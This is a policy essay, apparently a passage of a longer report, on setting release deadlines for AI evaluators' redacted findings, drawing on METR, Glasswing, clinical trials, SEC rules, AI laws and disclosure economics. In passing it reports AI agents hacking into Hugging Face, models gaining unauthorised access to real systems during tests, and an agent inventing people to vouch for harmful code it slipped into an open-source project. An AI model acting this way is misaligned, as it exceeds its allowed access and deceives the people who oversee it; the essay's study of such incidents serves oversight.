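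OpenAI set narrower terms that summer, after its AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the scope the investigators agreed with OpenAI on 29 July excluded "How this behavior arose during training and how it could be addressed." OpenAI could also redact the report. Critics on an online forum argued that an investigation on these terms wasn't independent, particularly since OpenAI could refuse to invite the same people next time. With a release date, anything OpenAI redacted could have been published later, but the report still wouldn't have covered the excluded questions.

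A company may also have a veto and not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work.

The more important omissions in this case were in Anthropic's own report. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, METR's reviewers urged Anthropic to publish four items that it had left out of the public version. The private version included examples of worrying behaviour by Anthropic's models and how its monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two routes to sabotage were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They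 could recommend publication but not require it. Under a rule that set a release date, Anthropic would have had to publish the four items by that date or persuade someone else that they were still dangerous.

### Who decides what is sensitive

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto over what the team publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and that Anthropic decides whether something belongs in one of them.

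春夏冬 describes three tiers of evaluator:

- In the first, Anthropic chooses what the evaluator sees and has to approve publication.
- In the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in the agreed categories, but the evaluator can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.
- The third, which so far includes only METR, has similar publication rights and much deeper access.

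Reviewers with deep access don't always have the right to publish. Anthropic had the right to reject or redact SecureBio's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, even though SecureBio received the unredacted text, 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 follow-up questions.

METR's current principles for working with companies, published in October 2026, partly make up for redaction by letting METR say whether a company redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. METR did both in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence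 METR could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

These rights are worth having. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers therefore know that a well-informed outsider disagrees with Anthropic on an important point, though they can't see all the evidence.

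Neither right sets a date for releasing that evidence, though a date would be unusually easy to justify here. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential material that might help its rivals move faster. The commercial value of such material should fall as rivals catch up, and a fixed delay of 18 months would probably protect most of it. Tying release to mitigation makes little sense because the material isn't a live hazard like a working jailbreak, and no patch would make it safe to publish. If Anthropic thought a particular research method would still give rivals an advantage after 18 months, it could ask for longer, provided that someone else decided.

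Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of evaluators who work inside AI companies. The proposal would be a good place to add expiry dates for redactions.

Better technology for confidential testing doesn't determine who may publish the results. MINT describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. The test ran on secure hardware, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights. AVERI took no payment, but it still gave its results to Google in a confidential report and published no safety score.

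### How Anthropic loosened Glasswing's secrecy

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 to 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, access to Mythos, an unreleased model that is very good at finding software flaws. At first, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, had to report their findings to Anthropic and could not share them outside the programme. A bank that found a flaw in software its competitors also used would have had to rely on Anthropic to warn them.

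Anthropic changed the rule within about two months. Partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, if they follow responsible disclosure norms. The Next Web reports that regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing.

The new terms are clearly better for everyone outside the programme. But the old terms didn't oblige Anthropic to change them, and a partner that signed in April couldn't have known when it would be allowed to share its findings. The new terms also permit sharing without requiring it. Partners wouldn't have needed Anthropic to revise the terms if the original contract had let them share each flaw once a patch was out, or after 90 days.

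### Clinical-trial contracts: delay without a veto

Drug companies and universities have had a similar argument for decades. In the late 1980s, the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco to compare it with cheaper versions. She found that they worked equally well. Her contract forbade publication without the company's written consent, and in 1995 she withdrew her article shortly before a medical journal was due to print it. The article appeared in 1997, and in the meantime patients and insurers paid extra for Synthroid.

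Many universities now refuse such terms. The Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement, a standard contract used by many American research hospitals and drug companies, gives the sponsor 30 days to read a proposed article. The sponsor can make the researchers remove its confidential information and delay publication for another 60 days to apply for a patent. It can't use either power to suppress the study's results, because the contract excludes them from the confidential information it can remove.

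If a trial runs at several hospitals, each hospital may have to wait for a joint article before publishing its own results. Contracts usually limit this wait too, often to a year or 18 months after the trial ends. After that, the hospitals can publish even if the sponsor hasn't produced the joint article.

An AI contract could copy the exclusion for results almost word for word. The developer could remove a description of how it trained the model, but not the finding that the model helped with a pathogen. The 60-day limit would be harder to copy, because it works for patents by giving the sponsor time to file an application before publication, while a jailbreak may still work after 60 days. The limit therefore suits conclusions and most evidence, but not the details needed to reproduce an attack.

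A university can also insist on these terms more easily than a small AI evaluator can. Drug companies need access to hospitals' patients, while an AI developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can use another evaluator or its own staff.

### The Attorney General's limited power to delay

A stricter rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, gives companies listed on American stock exchanges four business days to publicly disclose a cyberattack after deciding that it is *material*, meaning important to investors. A company can't delay disclosure on the grounds that its systems are still vulnerable or that the news would hurt its share price. Only the US Attorney General can grant a delay under the rule, by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

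The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add another 30. A final delay of up to 60 days is possible in extraordinary circumstances, but only for national security. Any delay beyond these 120 days needs an order from the SEC. If the Attorney General does nothing, the company has to report on time.

AT&T learned in April 2024 that someone had copied the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The company could not decide for itself how long to delay telling the public. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and another on 5 June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, almost three months after learning of it.

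The SEC's rule also requires a company to describe the nature, scope, timing and likely effects of an attack, but lets it leave out details of its defences that would make recovery harder. This is much like publishing a finding's conclusion before the details needed to reproduce it.

A government official with the power to delay publication can have their own reasons for secrecy. Officials reportedly withheld the study of 139 ways round AI safeguards to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. The 120-day limit is as valuable as the choice of decision-maker because it prevents an official from hiding a finding permanently by repeatedly renewing the delay.

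### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

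The law doesn't require developers to publish the redacted text when the five years end. They could legally delete it then, even if it had become harmless long before. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to publish the text at that point unless a regulator agrees that it is still dangerous. Five years is too long to wait for a conclusion about a model in use, but it would be a reasonable final deadline for supporting evidence.

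SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The public can't obtain these reports through the state's public-records law. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law doesn't give evaluators the right to publish what their contracts forbid.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 let developers redact their published safety plans. Developers had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as they deployed the model plus five years, and show it to the state's Attorney General on request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Regulators may see more than the public does, but the act sets no date for publishing what a developer removed.

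Illinois went further by requiring independent audits of whether developers comply with its law. MINT reports that SB 315, signed in July 2026, will apply this requirement from January 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers will have to publish a high-level summary of each audit, but MINT describes no deadline for releasing the full version. A company could therefore comply while withholding the auditor's most troubling evidence from the public.

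The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the strictest time limit of the group. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings.

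That is about six weeks, and the code allows longer only when it is "exceptionally necessary," for example because publication would materially increase a large-scale risk. The code doesn't specify who decides this or how long the extra delay can last, so the exception could keep findings unpublished indefinitely. The limit covers only what these evaluators publish. Companies can publish their own safety reports in summary, leaving out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and the code sets no date for releasing the rest.

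In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. *Policy Pulse* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was also building a framework for disclosing sensitive AI-generated findings that could help attackers and defenders. In late June, it was still unclear where software flaws found by AI would be sent under the new system, or what legal protection researchers would have. The framework could include release dates, but none had been announced.

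The order's first effect was to make less information public. According to *Policy Pulse*, the government told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model evaluations. The center had completed more than 40. The work moved to a classified system run by the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. Britain's AI Security Institute continued to publish detailed results.

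None of these laws and policies sets a date for releasing redacted text. For now, an evaluator that wants one has to negotiate it.

### A model clause

The clause below is a starting point for a contract covering findings about dangerous abilities and jailbreaks. Findings about harmful behaviour that users can guard against need much earlier release dates. If anyone will be able to download the model, the conclusion should be published before the weights are released.

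1. The evaluator may publish its conclusion when the developer first gives any customer access to the model, or six months after the evaluator's private report, whichever comes first.
2. The evaluator may publish its evidence, without the details needed to reproduce the finding, once a fix passes the evaluator's retest or 12 months after the private report, whichever comes first.
3. The developer may remove trade secrets from either publication, but not the result itself.
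4. To delay a publication, the developer must apply to the reviewer named in this contract at least 14 days before the due date. It must state what serious harm publication would cause and what would end the danger. Embarrassment, legal liability, the launch schedule and the mere lack of a fix are not grounds for delay.
5. The reviewer may grant two extensions of up to 30 days each and must publish the fact of each one. If the reviewer delays a conclusion, the evaluator may publish a less specific version on the original date. If the reviewer gives no answer by the due date, the evaluator may publish.
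6. The reproduction details stay confidential until the reviewer approves their release. The reviewer must reconsider them every year and publish a general reason for any further delay.
7. Once a publication is due, the evaluator no longer needs the developer's consent. The developer may not sue the evaluator for publishing, or reduce the access it has promised under this contract.
8. These terms continue to apply if either side withdraws from the testing or ends the contract.

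In the pathogen case, the lawyers' letter of 5 April would arrive too late, because the company would have had to apply for an extension by 23 March. It would also have had to give a reason other than the launch. Without an extension, the nonprofit could publish its conclusion on 6 April.

If a reviewer doesn't respond, the clause releases the conclusion and the evidence, because reviewers can be slow, as the 20-year backlog of declassification appeals shows. The reproduction details stay secret, since a missed email shouldn't lead to the publication of a working method for making a pathogen. A negligent reviewer could therefore keep the details secret for years, but the public would still know what the evaluator had found.

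Choosing the reviewer may be the hardest part of the negotiation. A government institute would have the expertise, but its government might tell it to stay quiet. A private expert needs to be paid, probably by the developer. MINT reports that Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested that in AI audits "auditees can pay but not select," and the same rule would suit this job. The developer could pay a fixed fee while a university or professional body chose the reviewer. The contract should also name a substitute in case the reviewer resigns or has a conflict of interest.

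Only the seventh term changes what happens when the developer refuses. It protects the access that the developer has already promised, but it can't make the developer hire the same evaluator again, and a small nonprofit may be unable to afford a court case, even one it would win. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if METR, SecureBio and the government institutes all insisted on the same clause, because a developer couldn't then get weaker terms by switching between them. Legislators could go further by making longer restrictions on publication unenforceable, which would protect evaluators who had no bargaining power when they signed.

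## Would a deadline stop findings from being buried?

The model clause would let the nonprofit publish its conclusion on launch day, and that date might also change what the developer does beforehand. If it knows in March that a bad result will come out on 6 April, it may finish the filter first or postpone the launch. The argument that deadlines deter burial has three premises:

1. Burial pays because a developer that hides a bad result looks the same to outsiders as one that found nothing.
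2. A developer that commits to a date before it knows the results can't back out when they turn out badly.
3. Once publication is certain, fixing the problem early and reporting it honestly costs less than hiding it.

### Why silence should look suspicious

Economists have studied this kind of silence since about 1980, mostly among sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. Suppose five developers each have a different safety grade, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Customers know that every developer has a grade. A developer can hide its grade but can't lie about it.

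If all five developers stay silent, customers assume each has the average grade, which is 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing, so they do. Customers now know that the silent developers have a 1, 2 or 3, and assume 2. The developer with a 3 therefore publishes, which lowers the average to 1.5, and then the developer with a 2 publishes too. Customers can then infer that the only silent developer has a 1.

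Economists call this *unravelling*. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a version of it for a salesman and a buyer, using essentially the same argument as an earlier paper by Sanford Grossman. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. If the disclosure of AI safety findings worked this way, burying them would be pointless and a deadline unnecessary.

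But the proof holds only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something. Milgrom acknowledged this and left it to others to study cases where the buyer can't.

### When nobody knows whether evidence exists

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move their company's share price. One answer is that investors don't know whether a manager has learned anything, and a manager who has learned nothing can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) build on this answer in *Not Only What But also When*.

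Suppose there are 1,000 AI models, of which 700 are safe and 300 are unsafe. Testing gives clear evidence for half of the models in each group and is inconclusive for the rest. Developers publish the clear evidence if it shows that a model is safe and hide it otherwise.

| What happens | Unsafe models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes good evidence | 0 | 350 |
| The developer hides bad evidence | 150 | 0 |
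| Testing finds nothing conclusive | 150 | 350 |

Outsiders hear nothing about 650 models, and 300 of those are unsafe. Silence therefore raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 30% to about 46%:

*0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46*

That is bad for a developer's reputation, but much better than publishing proof that its model is unsafe. The 150 developers with something to hide benefit because there is nothing to report about the 350 safe models.

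The result depends on how often people expect tests to give clear evidence. If they expected it nine times out of ten, silence would raise their estimate of the chance of danger to 81%. If they expected it one time in ten, their estimate would be only 32%. Findings are therefore easiest to bury where testing is rare or unreliable.

AI is still closer to that situation than it should be, because a company that doesn't report its results hardly stands out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release, although 9 published a list of the risks they consider.

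A complete public register would list the 150 hidden results, and anyone who saw an entry could be certain that the model was unsafe. It would also help the developers that found nothing, because the chance that each of the other 500 models with no published finding is dangerous would fall back to 30%.

In this example, the register reveals which models are unsafe before any deadline. Real registers would be less informative, because developers also withhold findings for other reasons. If developers withheld reassuring results for 50 of the safe models to protect test questions, the register would have 200 entries, and a quarter of them would concern safe models. Readers would learn which ones when the deadline passed and the results were published. If developers also left half of the bad results off the register, a model with no published results and no entry would still have a 39% chance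 of being unsafe.

### Promising before the results are in

Before testing, each developer in the example has a 15% chance of finding bad evidence and a good reason to promise to publish its findings. If customers believe the promise, they will take later silence to mean that testing found nothing, and will put the chance of danger at 30% instead of 46%.

A developer that agreed to a deadline would want to break that promise after a bad result, so the contract has to let the evaluator publish without the developer's consent.

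Few developers have made such promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave all 12 companies a score of 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Anthropic had the highest score for promising to share evaluation results, at 77%, but its framework also lacked a commitment to independent reporting. Anthropic has since given up its veto over what METR's embedded team publishes.

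One likely explanation is that customers don't penalise companies for withholding findings, though the theory assumes they do. The risk that a coding assistant might help a stranger grow a pathogen gives a business little reason to pay less for it. For dangers like that, regulators would have to be the ones who treat silence with suspicion, and they would need the power to delay a launch or demand the evidence.

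The public also cannot rely on the market to reward promptness. Guttman and colleagues modelled a manager who may learn up to two results over two periods. If only one result comes out, the final share price is higher when the manager published it late, because investors then think it less likely that the manager is hiding the other one. The model is about share prices, not safety, but it weakens the hope that developers will publish quickly to look honest.

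### When fixing becomes cheaper than hiding

Whether a deadline makes a developer fix a problem depends on how much longer the model will be on sale when the finding is published. Suppose a model will sell for six months before its successor replaces it. Publishing a damaging finding would cost the developer $20 million a month in lost sales, unless it had already spent $50 million to fix the problem.

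| When the conclusion comes out | Sales lost without a fix | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | $120 million | Fix it |
| Two months after launch | $80 million | Fix it |
| Four months after launch | $40 million | Leave it |
| Never | Nothing | Leave it |

A deadline later than about three and a half months after launch does not deter a developer from selling a flawed model. If publication is due in the fourth month, the developer can sell the model, publish on time as promised and still gain overall. The public eventually learns the result, so the finding is not buried, but the rule has only postponed the embarrassment, and customers have used the flawed model in the meantime.

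Some models are replaced sooner than this. Anthropic launched a successor to Fable 5 within about three months. If a model is replaced after three months and the costs are the same, the conclusion would have to be published within about two weeks of launch for fixing the problem to be the cheaper choice. A 90-day delay counted from launch would end too late to affect the decision.

Extensions weaken the incentive in the same way. The model clause requires the conclusion by launch and allows at most two 30-day extensions, so the developer in the six-month example would still fix the problem. If it could renew the delay every month, four extensions would make hiding the problem cheaper than fixing it. Unlimited extensions would defeat the deterrent even if the developer eventually published everything.

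These figures don't include the harm to a developer's reputation. Customers who learn that it knowingly sold them a flawed model may avoid the next one, so even late publication could reduce its sales. But the executive who approved the launch may have left before the findings are published. A deadline also gives the developer no reason to finish a fix much before the date. If no fix exists, a deadline can only make the developer choose between launching with the findings public and not launching.

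### Would developers test less?

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) showed that companies have less reason to investigate their products if they must publish whatever they find. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one.

The earlier example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose customers will pay $100 million for a model they know is safe and nothing for one they know is unsafe, with the price falling in proportion to the risk. If developers can hide bad results, a developer that stays silent earns $54 million. A developer that tests has a 35% chance of getting good evidence and earning $100 million, and otherwise it stays silent and earns $54 million. It earns $70 million on average, so testing is worth $16 million to it.

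Now suppose that developers must publish everything immediately. Customers know that a silent developer has no evidence, so it earns $70 million without testing. If it does test, it has a 35% chance of earning $100 million, a 15% chance of earning nothing and a 50% chance of earning $70 million. The average is still $70 million, so it has no commercial reason to pay for a test. (In the fuller model by Polinsky and Shavell, testing keeps some of its value, but less than under voluntary disclosure.)

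They conclude that either forced or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Forced disclosure gives the public more of what companies know, but voluntary disclosure encourages companies to find out more. A delay reduces the penalty for finding something bad, so it should discourage testing less than immediate publication would, though a longer delay also does less to deter companies from burying findings.

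The best reply is to require the tests as well as their publication. Polinsky and Shavell agree that forced disclosure would be clearly better if the government could perfectly control what companies investigate. In practice it can't. They note, for example, that American rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A legal list of AI tests would probably have similar gaps, and it would quickly go out of date as AI systems gained new abilities.

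Making a company pay for all the harm its product causes would also help keep a publication deadline from discouraging safety tests. In one model, customers who know they will be fully compensated don't care about the risk, so publishing the findings doesn't affect sales or the company's reasons to test. A developer could compensate customers for deleted files, but a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer could pay.

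Registering tests in advance could have a similar drawback. Herresthal, an economist at the University of Bonn, compared hidden and observable testing when the decision maker has a higher safety standard than the tester. If the decision maker is inclined to keep the product and the two standards are far apart, both sides do better with hidden testing. If the standards are closer, hidden testing helps the tester but hurts the decision maker. A regulator whose safety standard is much higher than a developer's may therefore learn more by letting the developer run some tests in private, though this depends on the developer choosing to publish its good results.

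### Refusing outsiders, or choosing lenient ones

A developer that still wants to test can do so without outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that developers may be more willing to host evaluators inside their companies if little or nothing becomes public. But in that case the public can't judge the work, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems. Under one option the paper describes, the developer has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps control of the report.

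A developer that wants a veto over publication may not accept a deadline instead. Unless all evaluators insist on the same terms or the law requires access, an evaluator may have to choose between testing confidentially and not testing at all. Confidential testing can still make a model safer, since the developer learns what is wrong, but the public has no findings to check.

Developers can also accept a release date and then hire an undemanding evaluator. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, concluded that when sellers choose the tests for their own products, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate. An AI developer could commission a test that its model will easily pass, then publish little more than the fact that it passed. The paper suggests raising the standard for passing. An AI rule should also require the evaluator to publish its scores,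 and someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator.

A harder problem is that developers can keep results informal so that they never count as findings. An engineer might try a new jailbreak, see it work and mention it only in a phone call. If the rule covers only "completed evaluations", the developer doesn't have to publish the result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the government can at least sometimes tell whether a company has information, and this trick is meant to prevent that.

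The rule could cover any result that staff record or report to a manager, and let an independent reviewer inspect the test logs. But a rule that covered every passing remark would encourage staff to write less down, which would also make problems harder to fix. Requiring staff to register tests in advance would help with planned tests, but not with chance discoveries.

### Did publication terms narrow testing in 2026?

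Outsiders lost access to Anthropic's unreleased models twice in the summer of 2026. The evidence doesn't show that publication terms caused either loss.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Someone had mistakenly left a third-party test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models while it improved containment. The evaluations resumed under new conditions, including real-time monitoring and sealed environments with no internet access by default. None of the listed conditions restricts what evaluators can publish. *Policy Pulse* made the fair complaint that outside testing had narrowed just as cyber abilities were advancing, but it too attributed the pause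 to the July incidents.

The other case looks more suspicious. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its tests, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent made up people to vouch for harmful code that it was trying to slip into a genuine open-source project, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Within weeks, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed an Anthropic pre-release test.

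American policy seems to have been the obstacle, rather than Anthropic punishing the institute for publishing its report. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" and reports that the aim was to secure American systems first. In October, the British government said that it had worked with Washington to keep its access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

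The official's account doesn't explain everything. The institute had tested Mythos 5, which the US government had also restricted, and the British government told ITPro that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in the same period. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so retaliation remains possible, but the White House request is the better-supported explanation.

Both cases show that an evaluator can lose access for reasons unrelated to its contract. If a foreign government prevents a test, there are no findings for a release date to protect. The British minister responsible for AI, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that testing would continue but wouldn't promise that the arrangement was permanent. There is no sign that a publication deadline was at issue in either case, so they can't show how developers would respond to one.

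### What a finding is worth once the model is old

A finding is most useful before launch, when the developer can still change the safeguards or cancel the release. After launch, it can help customers decide how to use the model and regulators decide whether to intervene. Once customers have moved to a successor, it can no longer protect them from the old model, but it may still be relevant to the new one.

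Problems can persist from one model to the next. Anthropic attributed the summer's incidents partly to two faults it had already described in its reports on earlier models: explaining away evidence that a target was real, and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. People can therefore use evidence about an old model to learn what to look for in its successor. But publishing that evidence didn't prevent the incidents, so it is useful only if someone acts on it.

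Old results also help people judge new ones. In an Anthropic simulation that Ticong cites, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. If Anthropic had buried the older result, readers would have seen an alarming figure but not the large improvement. Anthropic warns that the simulation doesn't predict behaviour in the real world.

A product's name can change while the underlying model stays the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a dangerous ability in one is likely to exist in the other, even if ordinary users can't use it. Before treating a finding as out of date, an evaluator should check whether the developer still sells the model under another name and whether its successor has the same problem.

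Late publication also lets people compare what a developer knew at launch with what it told them. If the company in the pathogen case had claimed in writing, with the nonprofit's two pages in hand, that its safeguards were effective, publishing those pages a year later would help a court, a regulator considering the company's next model, and the next evaluator negotiating a contract. It would be too late for a customer who wanted to avoid the model.

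## What happened where publication deadlines were tried

The case for deadlines has so far relied mostly on models of how developers ought to behave. No AI developer is known to have worked under a deadline for publishing its own test results. But software vendors have faced publication deadlines since 2000, Anthropic sets them for the flaws its models find in other people's software, and American law imposes one on clinical trials. These cases offer some evidence on whether a deadline gets information published and whether it leads to faster fixes.

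### Do vendors patch faster once a flaw is public?

Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, who helped build the 2008 model of how long to keep a flaw secret, also helped measure how vendors react to publication. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published security flaws. It found that a vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day if the flaw was public.

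Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw. The chance that it has released a patch would reach 50% after about ten weeks. If publishing the flaw raised the daily chance to 2.5%, this would take about four weeks.

This is the best evidence that publication speeds up repairs, but the data are more than twenty years old. Flaws weren't chosen for publication at random, so the public ones may have differed from the secret ones in ways the study couldn't adjust for. The study also measured what vendors did once a flaw was public, while a deadline is supposed to work mainly through the threat of publication.

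Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyses data from the same research. In the raw data, vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner than public ones. The post suggests this was because people tended to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fixed the worst ones first. But after adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a later version.

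That conclusion is doubtful. The models explain little of the variation, and the post includes some admitted "hand waving". Positive numbers in the printed results mean faster patching, as with open-source software, and the average effect for private reports is also positive. Unless the post mislabels that variable, its model links private reports to faster patching. The post shouldn't count as independent support for the 2010 study.

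### Project Zero's record

Google's Project Zero has a much longer record. By July 2025, it had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, and it calculated that vendors had fixed the other 95.5% in time. Its public register, *Reporting Transparency*, allows a similar count for 2026. The table compares the 46 reports from 2026 whose 90 days had ended by 3 November with the figures for the period since the 14-day grace period began.

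| Outcome | February 2015 to July 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 (85%) | 37 (80%) |
| Fixed in the next 14 days | 238 (12%) | 3 (7%) |
| Not fixed in time | 60 (3%) | 6 (13%) |

The 2026 column may include a few flaws that vendors declined to fix, and one of the six late flaws still had time to qualify for the grace period. With only 46 reports, the rise from 3% to 13% could be chance, especially since five of the six late flaws are in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Google was also slow the year before, when three flaws in BigWave, a component of Pixel phones, took about 200 days to fix, according to Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*.

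Vendors had fixed or closed only 15 of the 46 within 30 days, the limit that will apply from January 2028. They could probably have dealt with more in that time, since they had no deadline that short, but most will have to work much faster.

### Why the success rate has no comparison group

The 95.5% figure shows that vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but not how many would have taken longer without one. Project Zero gives every vendor a deadline, so there is no similar set of flaws from the same years that it reported without one.

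The closest available comparison is the decade before Project Zero, when Google's researchers set no deadlines and many fixes took more than six months. Project Zero also says that one vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years and that another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. It doesn't name the vendors and may have chosen the most flattering examples. Software companies were also getting better at security for other reasons, such as automatic updates.

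Average fix times fell while the deadline was in force. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, reported that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix flaws reported in 2019 and 52 days to fix those reported in 2021. The vendor averages suggest that about two-thirds of the fall came from a mixed group of vendors that each received fewer reports. That group's average dropped from 63 days to 29, which Schoen warns may reflect a change in which products the team tested. Microsoft and Apple each improved by less than ten days, and Google got slightly slower.

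Project Zero's reports are unusual too. Schoen notes that vendors may handle them faster because they trust the team and know it will publish. Some vendors put Project Zero's reports first, so some of that speed may come from delaying other people's reports.

Project Zero could soon produce better evidence, when it cuts its deadline from 90 days to 60 for flaws it reports on or after 2 February 2027. Comparing fix times for reports sent just before and just after the change would largely rule out slow trends, such as better AI tools, as the cause of any difference. The comparison won't be perfect, because vendors know the date in advance and may start fixing flaws faster before then.

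### Anthropic's overdue flaws

Anthropic's ledger of flaws in open-source software lets outsiders see how a company applies a deadline it set for itself. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12%. That percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because about half the reports had been sent since early September and their deadlines had not yet passed. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic published on time.

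Critics often cite 217 fixes rather than 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the lower total, only 15 more than in September, and Poireault (2026) reported the same number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, explains that 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed". The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, and that count had risen by 208 since September. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

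Garrity's earlier reviews for VulnCheck are more useful for judging the deadline. On 9 June, he counted ten flaws that Anthropic still hadn't revealed after more than 90 days. Another 168 were due within 30 days, a period he called "the real test" of the ledger. In September, he reported that Anthropic hadn't updated the ledger between its launch on 22 May and about the start of September. So none of the 168 could have appeared there on time, although maintainers may have published some of them elsewhere.

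On 16 November, Anthropic announced a 30-day extension for its overdue serious flaws. The extension runs until about 16 December, after which Anthropic has promised to publish the reports. The company didn't say how many flaws were overdue. A copy of its dashboard from 21 November still had the figures from 2 November.

### A broken promise, an exception or overload?

More than five months after Garrity had counted the first overdue flaws, Anthropic announced that it had missed its deadline. Its policy committed it to little, since it set only a target and allowed exceptions. Anthropic may therefore not have broken the policy as written.

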